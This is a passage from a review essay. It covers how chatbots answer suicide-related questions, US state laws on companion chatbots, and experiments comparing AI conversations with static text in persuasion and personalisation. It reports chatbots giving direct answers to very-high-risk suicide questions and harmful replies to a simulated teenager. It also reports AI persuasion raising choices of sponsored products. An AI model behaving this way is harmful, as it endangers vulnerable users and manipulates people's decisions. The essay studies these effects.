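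### Tests of how chatbots answer

Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots withhold dangerous detail and refer people to help, the two rules that transfer most easily to conversation. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low to very high. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. The review found that chatbots in other studies of the period also did adequately at the extremes and poorly in between, where the right response depends most on who is asking.

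McBain's group had earlier tested whether models could judge other people's replies to someone with suicidal thoughts. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude performed about as well as counsellors, nurses and psychiatrists had in other studies. But all three models tested rated replies as more appropriate than experts did. Recognising a good reply in a list is also easier than writing one to a person who may respond.

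In the larger follow-up, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to newer versions of the three chatbots and to Grok and Llama in March 2026. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. This produced 30,000 replies. Another language model classified each reply by whether it was direct, meaning that it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Its classifications matched those of human raters for 96% of a sample, but the match was 90% for high-risk questions.

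On the websites, 4.6% of replies to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 24.8% through the API. For high-risk questions the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Much of the caution on a company's website therefore comes from layers around the model, such as filters and standing instructions, which an app built on the API may lack. Cantor and colleagues gave the API models no instructions of their own, so a careful developer's app would probably fall between the two. Gemini was an exception, answering directly slightly more often on its website than through the API.

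Direct answers can be appropriate, which makes overall rankings of the chatbots misleading. When a question came from a person who said they were having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, four chatbots answered directly on their websites at least 90 times out of 100, typically encouraging the person to seek help and explaining where to find it. Grok never answered directly on its website, and this measure counts its refusals the same as refusals to discuss suicide methods. Cantor and colleagues warn that a refusal can do harm if it leaves the person without support.

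Another question came from someone who felt they had tried everything and asked whether suicide can ever be justified. Gemini's website answered directly 52 times out of 100, ChatGPT's 34 times and the others 3 times each. The score does not distinguish an answer that argues gently for staying alive from one that concedes that suicide can be justified, a difference that matters greatly to the person asking.

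The referral figures are easier to interpret. About a third of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions did not mention a crisis service or mental health professional (26% on the websites and 36% through the API). These answers clearly broke a rule that is very easy to follow.

Each of the 39,000 replies in the two studies of the 30 questions answered a single, isolated message. This design is repeatable and suits the rules it tests, because it treats each reply like a very short article. But it cannot show whether a chatbot asks a follow-up question, responds to a change in the user's mood or complies with a request after refusing it four times. Cantor and colleagues say they plan to test longer exchanges next.

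Other teams have started to test whole conversations, usually with a second language model playing the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with users who varied in their level of risk and how openly they disclosed it. Clinicians rated the chatbots' behaviour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* covers conversations of up to ten turns and scores every exchange, so researchers can see when the risk increases. Researchers can give a simulated user any history without endangering anyone, but it may not hesitate, hint or withdraw as a real person would.

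Tests with fictional teenagers show why the form of a disclosure matters. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reviews several of these tests and reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements, and most now offer crisis resources. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, 44% of the replies contained harmful content. A chatbot can respond well to an explicit statement and still respond badly to someone who approaches the subject gradually.

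### Laws written for conversation

Since late 2025, American states have begun to require suicide protocols for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

California's SB 243, a law in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). An operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. If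 the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests that the definition may cover general assistants and tutors as well as apps sold as companions, because it is based on what a system can do. California exempts video-game characters only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health, so a character that talks freely would not be exempt.

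The duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to the public. That may be a small company whose product uses another firm's API, where Cantor and colleagues found the weaker protection. The company would have to add the missing safeguards itself, perhaps without any clinical staff.

Most of California's protocol consists of the two publishing rules that researchers already test: avoiding harmful content and providing information on help. It also requires a response when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, which improves on the media guidelines, but it doesn't specify what to do if the person keeps talking about suicide after the referral. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. A high count could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that many of its users are distressed, or that it displays a crisis line number whenever anyone mentions death.

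Oregon's SB 1546 goes further by requiring operators to use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot will intervene when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. As Gluck points out, the law does not define this intervention, so operators could comply with anything from a second message to a transfer to a trained person. Washington's HB 2225 focuses on content and explicitly requires measures against replies that encourage self-harm or describe how to do it. It allows either an automated system or a human to make the referral. Both laws will take effect on 1 January 2027.

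According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California added to its own rules on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills on children's internet use that includes limits on chatbot sessions. Like the reminders to take a break, these limits regulate the length of an exchange as well as its content. They may reduce the time a teenager spends with a chatbot, but if a session ends while someone is in crisis, the operator will still need a safe way to hand the conversation over.

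## Experiments that compare a conversation with a static text

The argument for treating dialogue as a separate risk depends partly on its third premise, that each exposure is more persuasive when the AI can tailor its message, rebut objections and continue the conversation. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to a conversation or a text with the same aim. Doing so with harmful content about suicide would be unethical, so the evidence comes from experiments on political opinions, conspiracy theories, vaccination and shopping.

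The results appear to conflict. In some experiments the conversation was clearly more persuasive than the text, and in others it had no advantage. Much of this is because the experiments differed in how good the text was and in how small a gap they could detect.

### A nine-minute chat and a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports by far the largest comparison for which the size of each group is clear. The researchers ran three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025, mainly to learn which models and techniques persuade best. But in two of them, a small group read a message instead of having a conversation.

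Each participant received one policy proposal, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. They rated their support on three 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing. An AI instructed to increase their support then either talked with them or wrote them a single message of about 200 words, and they rated the proposal again. Conversations could last up to ten turns, and participants could stop after two without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

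In the first experiment, 1,503 people read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6,686 talked with the same model. Compared with a control group, the message raised support by 6.05 points and the conversation by 8.80. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the conversation raised support by 2.94 points more than the message (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). In the third experiment, which used GPT-4.5, 926 people read a message and 2,625 had a conversation. The message raised support by 6.9 points, and the conversation raised it by 3.60 points more than the message did (2.55 to 4.65). The gaps barely changed when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded.

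Both formats used the same model, type of proposal and goal, but they differed in length and time taken. The static message moved people by 6 or 7 points, and the average conversation, which took eight minutes longer, moved them about 3 points more.

The instructions also differed. In conversations, the AI followed one of eight persuasion strategies, picked at random, while the AI that wrote the messages had no set strategy. This could have made the conversations more or less persuasive, because some strategies worked better than a plain instruction to be persuasive and others worked worse. The best strategy, which told the AI to supply facts and evidence, beat the plain instruction by 2.29 points, almost as much as conversations beat messages.

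For about half of the readers, the AI saw their first rating and written reasons before it wrote the message. These messages were single replies to the reader's reasons, so they were not strictly static media. The AI had the same information in about half of the conversations. Personalisation added little to the conversations, so the mixture probably does not distort the comparison much.

The researchers describe their result as conclusive evidence that conversation has a larger immediate effect than a static AI-written message. That description is fair for 200-word messages, but the result does not show that conversation has a larger effect than a 2,000-word article or a well-made film, which might hold someone's attention for as long as the conversation did.

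*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also suggests that conversation may benefit more than static messages as models improve. The gap between conversation and static messages was 0.66 points larger with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o, but this difference is well within the margin of error. The two experiments also covered different proposals, ten in the first and nearly 700 in the third. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the gap with current models could be larger or smaller.

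### Fifteen facts and a five-round dialogue

The gap between the conversation and the static text was wider when the text was weaker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run within days of major news events. The first followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second followed the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. Participants described in their own words what they thought had happened. The analysis covered those whose answers suggested belief in a conspiracy, 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

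Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which tried to talk them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with references to news organisations such as AP and Fox News. The remaining quarter debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theory by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.60 points (1.48 to 9.72) and 6.48 points (3.43 to 9.52), respectively. By subtraction, the list itself lowered belief by about 1 point, or 13% to 19% of the dialogue's effect.

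The list was a weak comparison because every reader saw the same facts, whatever their theory, and had to work out which of them counted against it. The AI could also make points that a list of facts leaves out. Soon after the assassination attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than it had in earlier dialogues about older conspiracy theories. It more often argued that missing information is not evidence of a plot, or asked questions that prompted people to reflect. A good essay could also make that argument and ask such questions, so the experiment compares different arguments as well as different formats.

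The list did better on a more general question. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation by 5.13 points compared with the pet debate and by 2.20 points compared with the list. The second difference could be due to chance. On these figures, the list had more than half of the dialogue's effect. One possible reason is that general facts are enough to support the official account, while countering a particular theory requires a specific answer.

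Uneven dropout makes the Trump result less certain. Among all participants, 32 people assigned to the dialogue left before the end, while nobody left the list group. If those people left because the AI annoyed them, leaving them out would make the dialogue look more effective than it was. Costello and colleagues therefore counted everyone who left as unchanged. They also ran a stricter check, in which they removed people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share, choosing the people whose removal would most reduce the dialogue's lead. The estimate still favored the dialogue in both experiments. After this check, the margin of error included zero in the Trump experiment, where only 96 believers had read the list, but not in the larger Kirk experiment.

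### A single reply to a person's own reasons

The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, compared the dialogue with a much stronger text, a single reply to the reasons each person had given for believing a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 had a three-round conversation with each of 336 people and wrote a single message to each of another 364. Its instructions were the same in both cases, except that it was told not to end the single message with a question. A control group of 203 people discussed something unrelated.

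Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message and 14.6 points after the dialogue. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.8% of the message group and 23.1% of the dialogue group ended below it. After adjusting for people's first ratings, the team estimated that the dialogue lowered belief by 2.82 points more than the message did. The interval ran from 0.06 points more for the message to 5.71 points more for the dialogue. The message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a wide interval of 58% to 101%.

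Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the first reply, with the next two rounds together adding perhaps 3 points. The single message was probably also much shorter than the dialogue. In the team's first experiment, which used the same three-round format with an older model, the AI's opening reply averaged about 445 of the conversation's 1,226 words. If GPT-5.2 divided its words similarly, the single message produced nearly four-fifths of the effect with just over a third of the text.

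More people dropped out of the dialogue group here too, 5.1% compared with 0.8% of the message group. When the team counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged, the dialogue's effect fell to 12.5 points, while the message's stayed at 10.3, or 82% of the dialogue's effect.

Costello and colleagues conclude that a large effect does not require a dialogue, although dialogue may add something. The first claim is secure because the single message was far more effective than the control conversation. It is less clear whether dialogue adds anything. The Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, was about two to one in favour of no difference between dialogue and the single message, which is very weak evidence.

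### Putting the results on one scale

These results are hard to compare as reported because a conversation that is "41% more persuasive" and a message that "retains 79%" of the effect are measured against different baselines. Both can be expressed as the share of the conversation's effect that the text alone achieves.

If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a message, the message has about 71% of the conversation's persuasive effect (100 ÷ 141). With GPT-4.5, where the gain is 52%, the figure is about 66% (100 ÷ 152).

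The first of these figures, 41%, needs a small correction because the published effects for GPT-4o give about 49% (2.94 points ÷ the message's 6.05). Dividing the message's effect by the conversation's (6.05 ÷ 8.80) gives 69%, slightly below the 71%. The message also moved people by about 6 points, not the 7 that the 41% implies.

A 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and a longer message that answered the person's own reasons had about four-fifths (79%, with an interval of 58% to 101%). The longer message may have come closer because it was a better text, but chance could also explain the difference, since the interval includes both of the lower figures. The 79% figure means that the conversation was about 27% more persuasive than the longer message, with a range from 1% less to 72% more.

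The results agree even more closely when measured in points. Conversation led static text by 2.94 points with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 and 2.82 with GPT-5.2. One group of researchers calls conversation substantially more persuasive and the other says dialogue is not necessary, but both found a gap of about 3 points. The UK experiments were large enough to distinguish that gap from zero, but the conspiracy experiment was too small.

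### Experiments in which conversation did not win

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for a political conversation over one generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* contrasts its findings sharply with this result and notes that the earlier work was smaller. The difference in size may partly explain the contrast, but the experiments also differed in country, topics and models.

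Walter (2025) used the same arguments in the conversation and the text, and found no advantage for the conversation. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of taking turns. If the AI cannot introduce new arguments, any extra persuasion would have to come from the exchange itself, for instance because people pay more attention or feel that someone is listening.

Sehgal and colleagues compared chatbots with a leaflet in a trial about vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The chatbots did no better than the leaflet. A good leaflet on this subject is much harder to improve on than a list of facts about a recent crime, because the common doubts about a vaccine are well known and the leaflet's writers can answer most of them in advance.

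*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, an experiment by Alavi and colleagues on recycling and public transport, also kept the core content the same across formats. This time, participants rated their experience with the chatbot more highly. However, each format had only about 14 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and people can enjoy a format more without changing their minds.

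### What each experiment held equal

Finding no difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. A common standard is the smallest true gap that an experiment would detect in four out of five repetitions, about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated gap. For the single-message experiment this is 4.6 points, the figure Costello and colleagues give. If the true gap were 3 points, an experiment of that size would miss it more often than not.

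The table shows the same calculation for the other experiments. The last two figures are rough because they assume groups of equal size and answers on a 0–100 scale that vary as much as those in the GPT-4.5 experiment. The figure for Argyle and colleagues is for each of their two experiments and assumes only four groups, so the true figure may be higher.

| Text compared with the conversation | Same arguments? | Same length? | Same time? | Same tailoring? | Smallest detectable gap | Conversation's lead |
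|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word message, GPT-4o | Same goal only | No | No | Same information about the person at the start | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | Same goal only | No | No | Same information about the person at the start | 1.5 points | 3.6 points |
| List of 15 facts, Trump experiment | No | No | No | No | About 5 points | 5.6 points |
| List of 15 facts, Kirk experiment | No | No | No | No | About 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
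| One reply to stated reasons, GPT-5.2 | Same goal only | No | No | In the first reply | 4.6 points | 2.8 points, uncertain |
| Generic political message, Argyle and colleagues | Same goal only | No | No | No | 2.6 points or more | None clear |
| Essay, Alavi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | About 15 points | On ratings of the experience |

None of the experiments in the table held length or time equal, so some of the 3-point gap could come from spending more time on the subject. To separate these factors from interactivity, researchers would need to give one group a text that takes as long to read as the conversation takes.

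The table also shows why the result from Argyle and colleagues deserves some weight. Each of their two experiments might have detected a gap of about 3 points, but only barely. Neither showed a clear advantage, which is mild evidence against a gap of that size on their topics and much weaker evidence against a gap of 1 point.

### Whether matching the content removes the advantage

One explanation for the null results is that conversations persuade through their content, so a text with the same content is equally persuasive. If so, the conversation's advantage should shrink as the text becomes more like the conversation, and across the experiments it roughly does. A list of general facts had less than a fifth of the dialogue's effect on people's own theories. A short persuasive message had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect, and a full reply to the person's reasons had about four-fifths.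 When Walter used identical arguments in both, the conversation had no advantage.

This pattern is suggestive, but the experiments behind it also differ in topic, model and audience. A short text may affect a political opinion differently from a belief about an assassination. Nobody has yet tested the whole range, from general facts to an exact match, on one topic with one model.

Matched content also fails to explain two of the null results. Argyle and colleagues did not fix the arguments in advance, and the conversation still had no clear advantage. In the HPV trial, the leaflet and the chatbots' replies had different authors and wording. The quality of the text better explains that result, since a leaflet can be as persuasive as a chatbot without containing the same points. By contrast, Alavi and colleagues found higher ratings for the chatbot when the arguments were the same, but the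 result is too small to provide much evidence.

Giving the chatbot and the static text the same content can also remove part of what makes a conversation useful. Suppose a parent worries only about a vaccine's side effects, and a leaflet covers ten subjects. A chatbot could spend the whole conversation on side effects. Requiring it to present all ten subjects makes the comparison fairer but prevents it from using what it learned about the parent. A null result would then show that taking turns adds little when the arguments are fixed, but an unrestricted chatbot could still have an advantage over the leaflet.

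To estimate how much influence an ordinary chatbot has, researchers should let it choose its own arguments, because in normal use nobody restricts it to the contents of a leaflet. The matched comparison is more useful for deciding whether a rule should cover only conversations or also long, tailored messages. If a single message that answers someone's reasons has four-fifths of the effect of a conversation, a rule that covers only conversations would still allow most of the persuasive effect.

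### A meta-analysis that answers a different question

A meta-analysis published in December 2025 measures how much more persuasive AI is than humans, so it does not show how much more persuasive a conversation is than a text. It combines twelve effect estimates from seven studies, eight for one-shot messages and four for interactive conversations.

Interactivity can affect an AI's persuasiveness and its advantage over humans very differently. Suppose written messages move people by 6 points and conversations move them by 9, whether the persuader is a human or an AI. The AI's advantage over humans is then zero in both formats, so comparing its advantage across formats would show no effect of interactivity, even though conversation is 50% more persuasive. Now suppose humans write good messages but are tired or slow in conversation. The AI's advantage would be larger in the interactive studies,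 even if its conversations were no more persuasive than its messages.

The comparison would be weak even with the right measure. The seven studies were not randomly assigned to a format, so the interactive ones may also have used newer models or easier topics. One side has only four estimates, so a single unusual result could change its average considerably.

### How long the advantage lasts

Nearly all of these results come from ratings that people gave within minutes of the conversation or text. The first UK experiment also included a follow-up a month later, by which time the conversation's lead had almost disappeared. The supplementary tables of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* give the remaining effect as 3.00 points for the message (1.51 to 4.50) and 3.17 for the conversation (2.14 to 4.19). These were half of the message's original effect and just over a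 third of the conversation's.

These estimates are imprecise, and a lead of about a point could remain. But the lead shrank by 2.84 points (interval 0.47 to 5.21), which is unlikely to be chance alone. The HPV trial had a similar result, with only the leaflet's effect lasting to 45 days.

The conspiracy experiments cannot show whether this pattern is general. Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately after the single message or dialogue. The researchers who used the fact lists followed people up, but they asked about later events and combined the list readers with people who had debated cats and dogs, so their results do not show whether the dialogue's advantage over the list lasted.

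It is not clear why the extra effect of a conversation would fade faster. People might forget more when they have heard more, or they might be reluctant to give a low rating straight after someone has patiently argued with them. In that case, politeness would account for part of the conversation's immediate advantage. However, Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants in anonymous online experiments rarely changed their answers to suit the researchers.

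A persuasive effect that fades within a month can still matter if people act on it before then, such as by buying a product. In an April 2026 experiment on online shopping, replacing the usual interface with a chat had little effect on people's choices. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, however, the share who chose a sponsored product rose to 61.2%. The experiment also supports the view that the format matters less than what the AI does with it.

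## Tailoring a message to the person

Long before chatbots existed, health researchers printed leaflets tailored to people's questionnaire answers. Their trials show what tailoring achieves when the recipient cannot reply.

An early review, *How effective is tailored print communication?*, covers eight comparisons between tailored leaflets and similar untailored ones. People read and remembered the tailored versions better, and more of them changed their behaviour in six of the eight comparisons. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies with 58,454 participants and found a correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and a change in health behaviour. If half of all participants changed, this correlation would mean that about 54% changed with tailored material and 46% without it. The gain is small, but health behaviour is harder to change than a rating on a screen.

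A questionnaire can record a person's traits, their reasons or both, so these results do not separate tailoring to a profile from tailoring to stated reasons. Experiments with language models come closer to separating the two.

### How a model tailors

Researchers usually tailor messages to a profile by pasting the person's recorded traits into the model's instructions. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about each participant, such as age, occupation and party, and asked for an argument of about 200 words that would persuade "Person X". They told the model to choose arguments, tone and style to suit that person, without mentioning the facts or revealing that it had them. The model therefore had to infer what would appeal to, say, a 60-year-old Republican nurse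 from generalisations about such people in its training.

Tailoring a message to a person's stated reasons requires less guesswork. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants first wrote down why they believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers gave the AI this explanation as the conversation's opening message, along with the person's belief rating, so that the AI could start by refuting those specific claims.

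A third technique uses a second model to judge draft replies. In two of the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For half of the participants, the second model also used their personal information to make this prediction.

Tailoring can change the content of a message or only its setting. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) calls the second kind contextualisation. For example, an accountant who hears a flood-defence budget explained as if it were an audit gets the same arguments as everyone else in more familiar terms. But if someone says the budget would take money from schools, a reply about schools changes the content.

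### What a profile adds on average

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the most precise estimate. Across all its methods of personalisation, support for a policy rose by 0.43 points more when the AI had information about the person than when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

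This figure mixes the two kinds of tailoring. In the first experiment, the AI received only the participant's rating and written reasons. The later experiments added nine more items, including age, ideology and trust in AI, and the gain stayed about as small. The comparison group also talked with an AI, so participants could raise their objections in their first reply and have them answered. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having the information in advance, and tailoring as a whole may add more.

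A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

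When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher (26% to 161%) than in debates between two humans without such data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher than in those human debates, a difference that could be due to chance. Measuring the effect of the data itself requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported that the difference between the two was statistically significant, but in September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher.

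The 49% gain is still the experiment's best estimate, and it would be substantial if accurate. But each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the width of the interval implies that the experiment could reliably detect only an increase in the odds of about 84% or more. The debate format also complicates the result, because in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. The final ratings therefore reflect the effects of both making one's own case and the opponent's arguments.

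### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about written messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals to suit particular personality traits or moral values. One prompt asked for an iPhone advert for someone "reserved and quiet". Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, people tended to prefer the messages that matched them, and 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to different personalities made no clear difference.

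Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from tailoring in a study of 8,587 Americans. Each person read one message about one of four political issues, except for a control group that read none. The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 points, a generic message by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong traits by 3.12. Giving the model nine facts about a person worked no better than giving it one. Argyle and colleagues also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

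Much of the disagreement about tailoring comes from the choice of baseline. When Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages on support for NATO, the generic message moved people by 8.37 points, the correctly tailored ones by 5.62 and the wrongly tailored ones by 0.96. Tailoring looks very successful when compared with wrongly tailored messages, but a campaign would have done better to use the generic one. In most of their experiments, Matz and colleagues compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and they acknowledge that this cannot show whether a good match helps or a bad match hurts.

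Their last experiment did include generic adverts, with mixed results. People who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. When the same people rated both adverts, the gain was $58. For Nike sneakers, neither comparison showed a clear gain. A holiday advert can emphasise many activities, from nightlife to museums, while a shoe advert has less to vary.

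The apparent effect of tailoring also depends on what a study measures. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an advert seemed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used a similar measure and found that people gave higher ratings to real political adverts that suited their openness to new experiences. But someone can rate an advert highly without changing their mind or buying anything. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of a message, the matched versions received higher ratings but did not clearly raise the amount people would pay or donate.

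| Experiment | Information used | Compared with | Participants | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Reasons, later with a profile | Conversation without the information | 76,977 in three experiments | 0.43 points of support |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine traits | Generic message | 8,587 | 1.4 points lower, uncertain |
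| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six traits | GPT-4 without the traits | 900 | 49% higher odds, uncertain |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | Generic advert | 297 | $117 for a trip, unclear for sneakers |

Sample size accounts for much of the remaining conflict. The reported P value for Hackenburg and Margetts's comparison implies an interval from about 3.6 points worse than the generic message to about 0.8 points better. A true gain of 0.43 points falls within that interval, so their result is compatible with the much larger later experiments. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that they did not show personalisation to be ineffective and say they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

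For political opinions, the average gain from a profile is therefore probably real but less than a point. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, as one explanation for their result, that GPT-4 reduced each group to its most typical opinion and so wrote to a stereotype. A more capable model than those tested might avoid this and guess more accurately what appeals to a particular person, but it would still have to infer that person's views from a few traits.

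### Answering a person's own reasons

A person's stated reasons should be more useful than a profile because the AI can address what supports the belief. To isolate this gain, researchers would compare a message that answers the person's reasons with a generic message that is equally long, well written and informative. No experiment appears to have reported this comparison.

The conspiracy experiments don't isolate the effect of tailoring. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, every conversation about a conspiracy theory was tailored, and in *Just the Facts*, even the single message answered the person's own reasons. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, the list of facts was neither interactive nor tailored, so its weaker effect could be due to either difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary personalisation separately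 from the amount and kind of evidence.

Their own results offer some indirect support for tailoring. The large majority of participants whose belief had fallen credited the facts, evidence and logic that the AI had applied to their claims, although people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. Answering someone's particular reasons also seems to weaken their belief in the whole theory, not only in the points the AI rebutted. One group rated a statement that described only the general theory, without the specific evidence they had cited. Belief fell by 13.3 points in this group and by 10.9 in the standard version, a difference that could be due to chance.

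*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* may already contain the data to test directly whether tailoring makes a static message more persuasive. The AI wrote 200-word messages for some participants, and it was given the reasons that a random half of them had for their views. But the published analysis of personalisation covers only the conversations. About 1,500 people read the messages in the first experiment, so comparing the two halves could reliably detect a gain only if it was roughly 4 points or more.

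A better design would send some people a reply that the AI had written to somebody else with the same belief but different reasons. Both groups would then read equally good replies, which would differ only in how well they fit the reader's own reasons. If the misdirected replies worked nearly as well, a persuader would gain little by asking for people's reasons.

Yazan and colleagues cite a contrary result from one experiment on advice. In two of three tasks, people agreed more with an AI that explained its advice using each person's own criteria for the decision.

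### Familiar examples and a friendly tone

*Personalized to Persuade*, published by Yazan and colleagues in May 2026, tested whether contextualisation and a warm tone help when the arguments stay the same. In the experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

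Every version of the assistant used the same prepared counterarguments. The contextualised versions said they would explain the counterarguments using the person's work, studies or hobbies, and then added suitable analogies. The warm versions praised the person's questions and used emojis.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Contextualisation or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument by adding about 21 words that had no bearing on the budget. Obvious tailoring may also have made people suspect that the assistant wanted to persuade them. This explanation would not apply to Hackenburg and Margetts's messages, whose tailoring was hidden.

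The experiment may overstate these losses. It had about 100 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the ones it found, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect. Participants also had no personal stake, because the setting was fictional. Even so, the experiment found no evidence that familiar examples make an argument more persuasive.

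Yazan and colleagues also measured reliance, meaning whether people followed the AI in their decision. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking with the assistant, depending on the version, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. The assistant encouraged people to reconsider the budget but never told them what to decide. The study had no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant had considerable influence without any tailoring.

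Yazan and colleagues warn that without an untailored version for comparison, researchers can mistake the AI's general persuasiveness for an effect of personalisation. They describe research by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy across three political experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised replies, and the difference between that group and the personalised one was not significant.

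### Assistants that remember

In all of these experiments, a researcher collected the information and gave it to the model. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can instead store what users tell them and use it in later conversations. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of memory, explains that models tend to lose track of details in very long inputs. Some systems therefore extract a structured profile from the chats and keep it up to date, rather than feeding the whole history back in.

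Memory makes it harder to distinguish tailoring to a profile from tailoring to a person's stated reasons. Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that she distrusts banks because her father lost his savings. When she asks about pensions in June, the assistant can tailor its answer to her reason for distrusting banks. No campaign database would hold that information, and she may have forgotten mentioning it.

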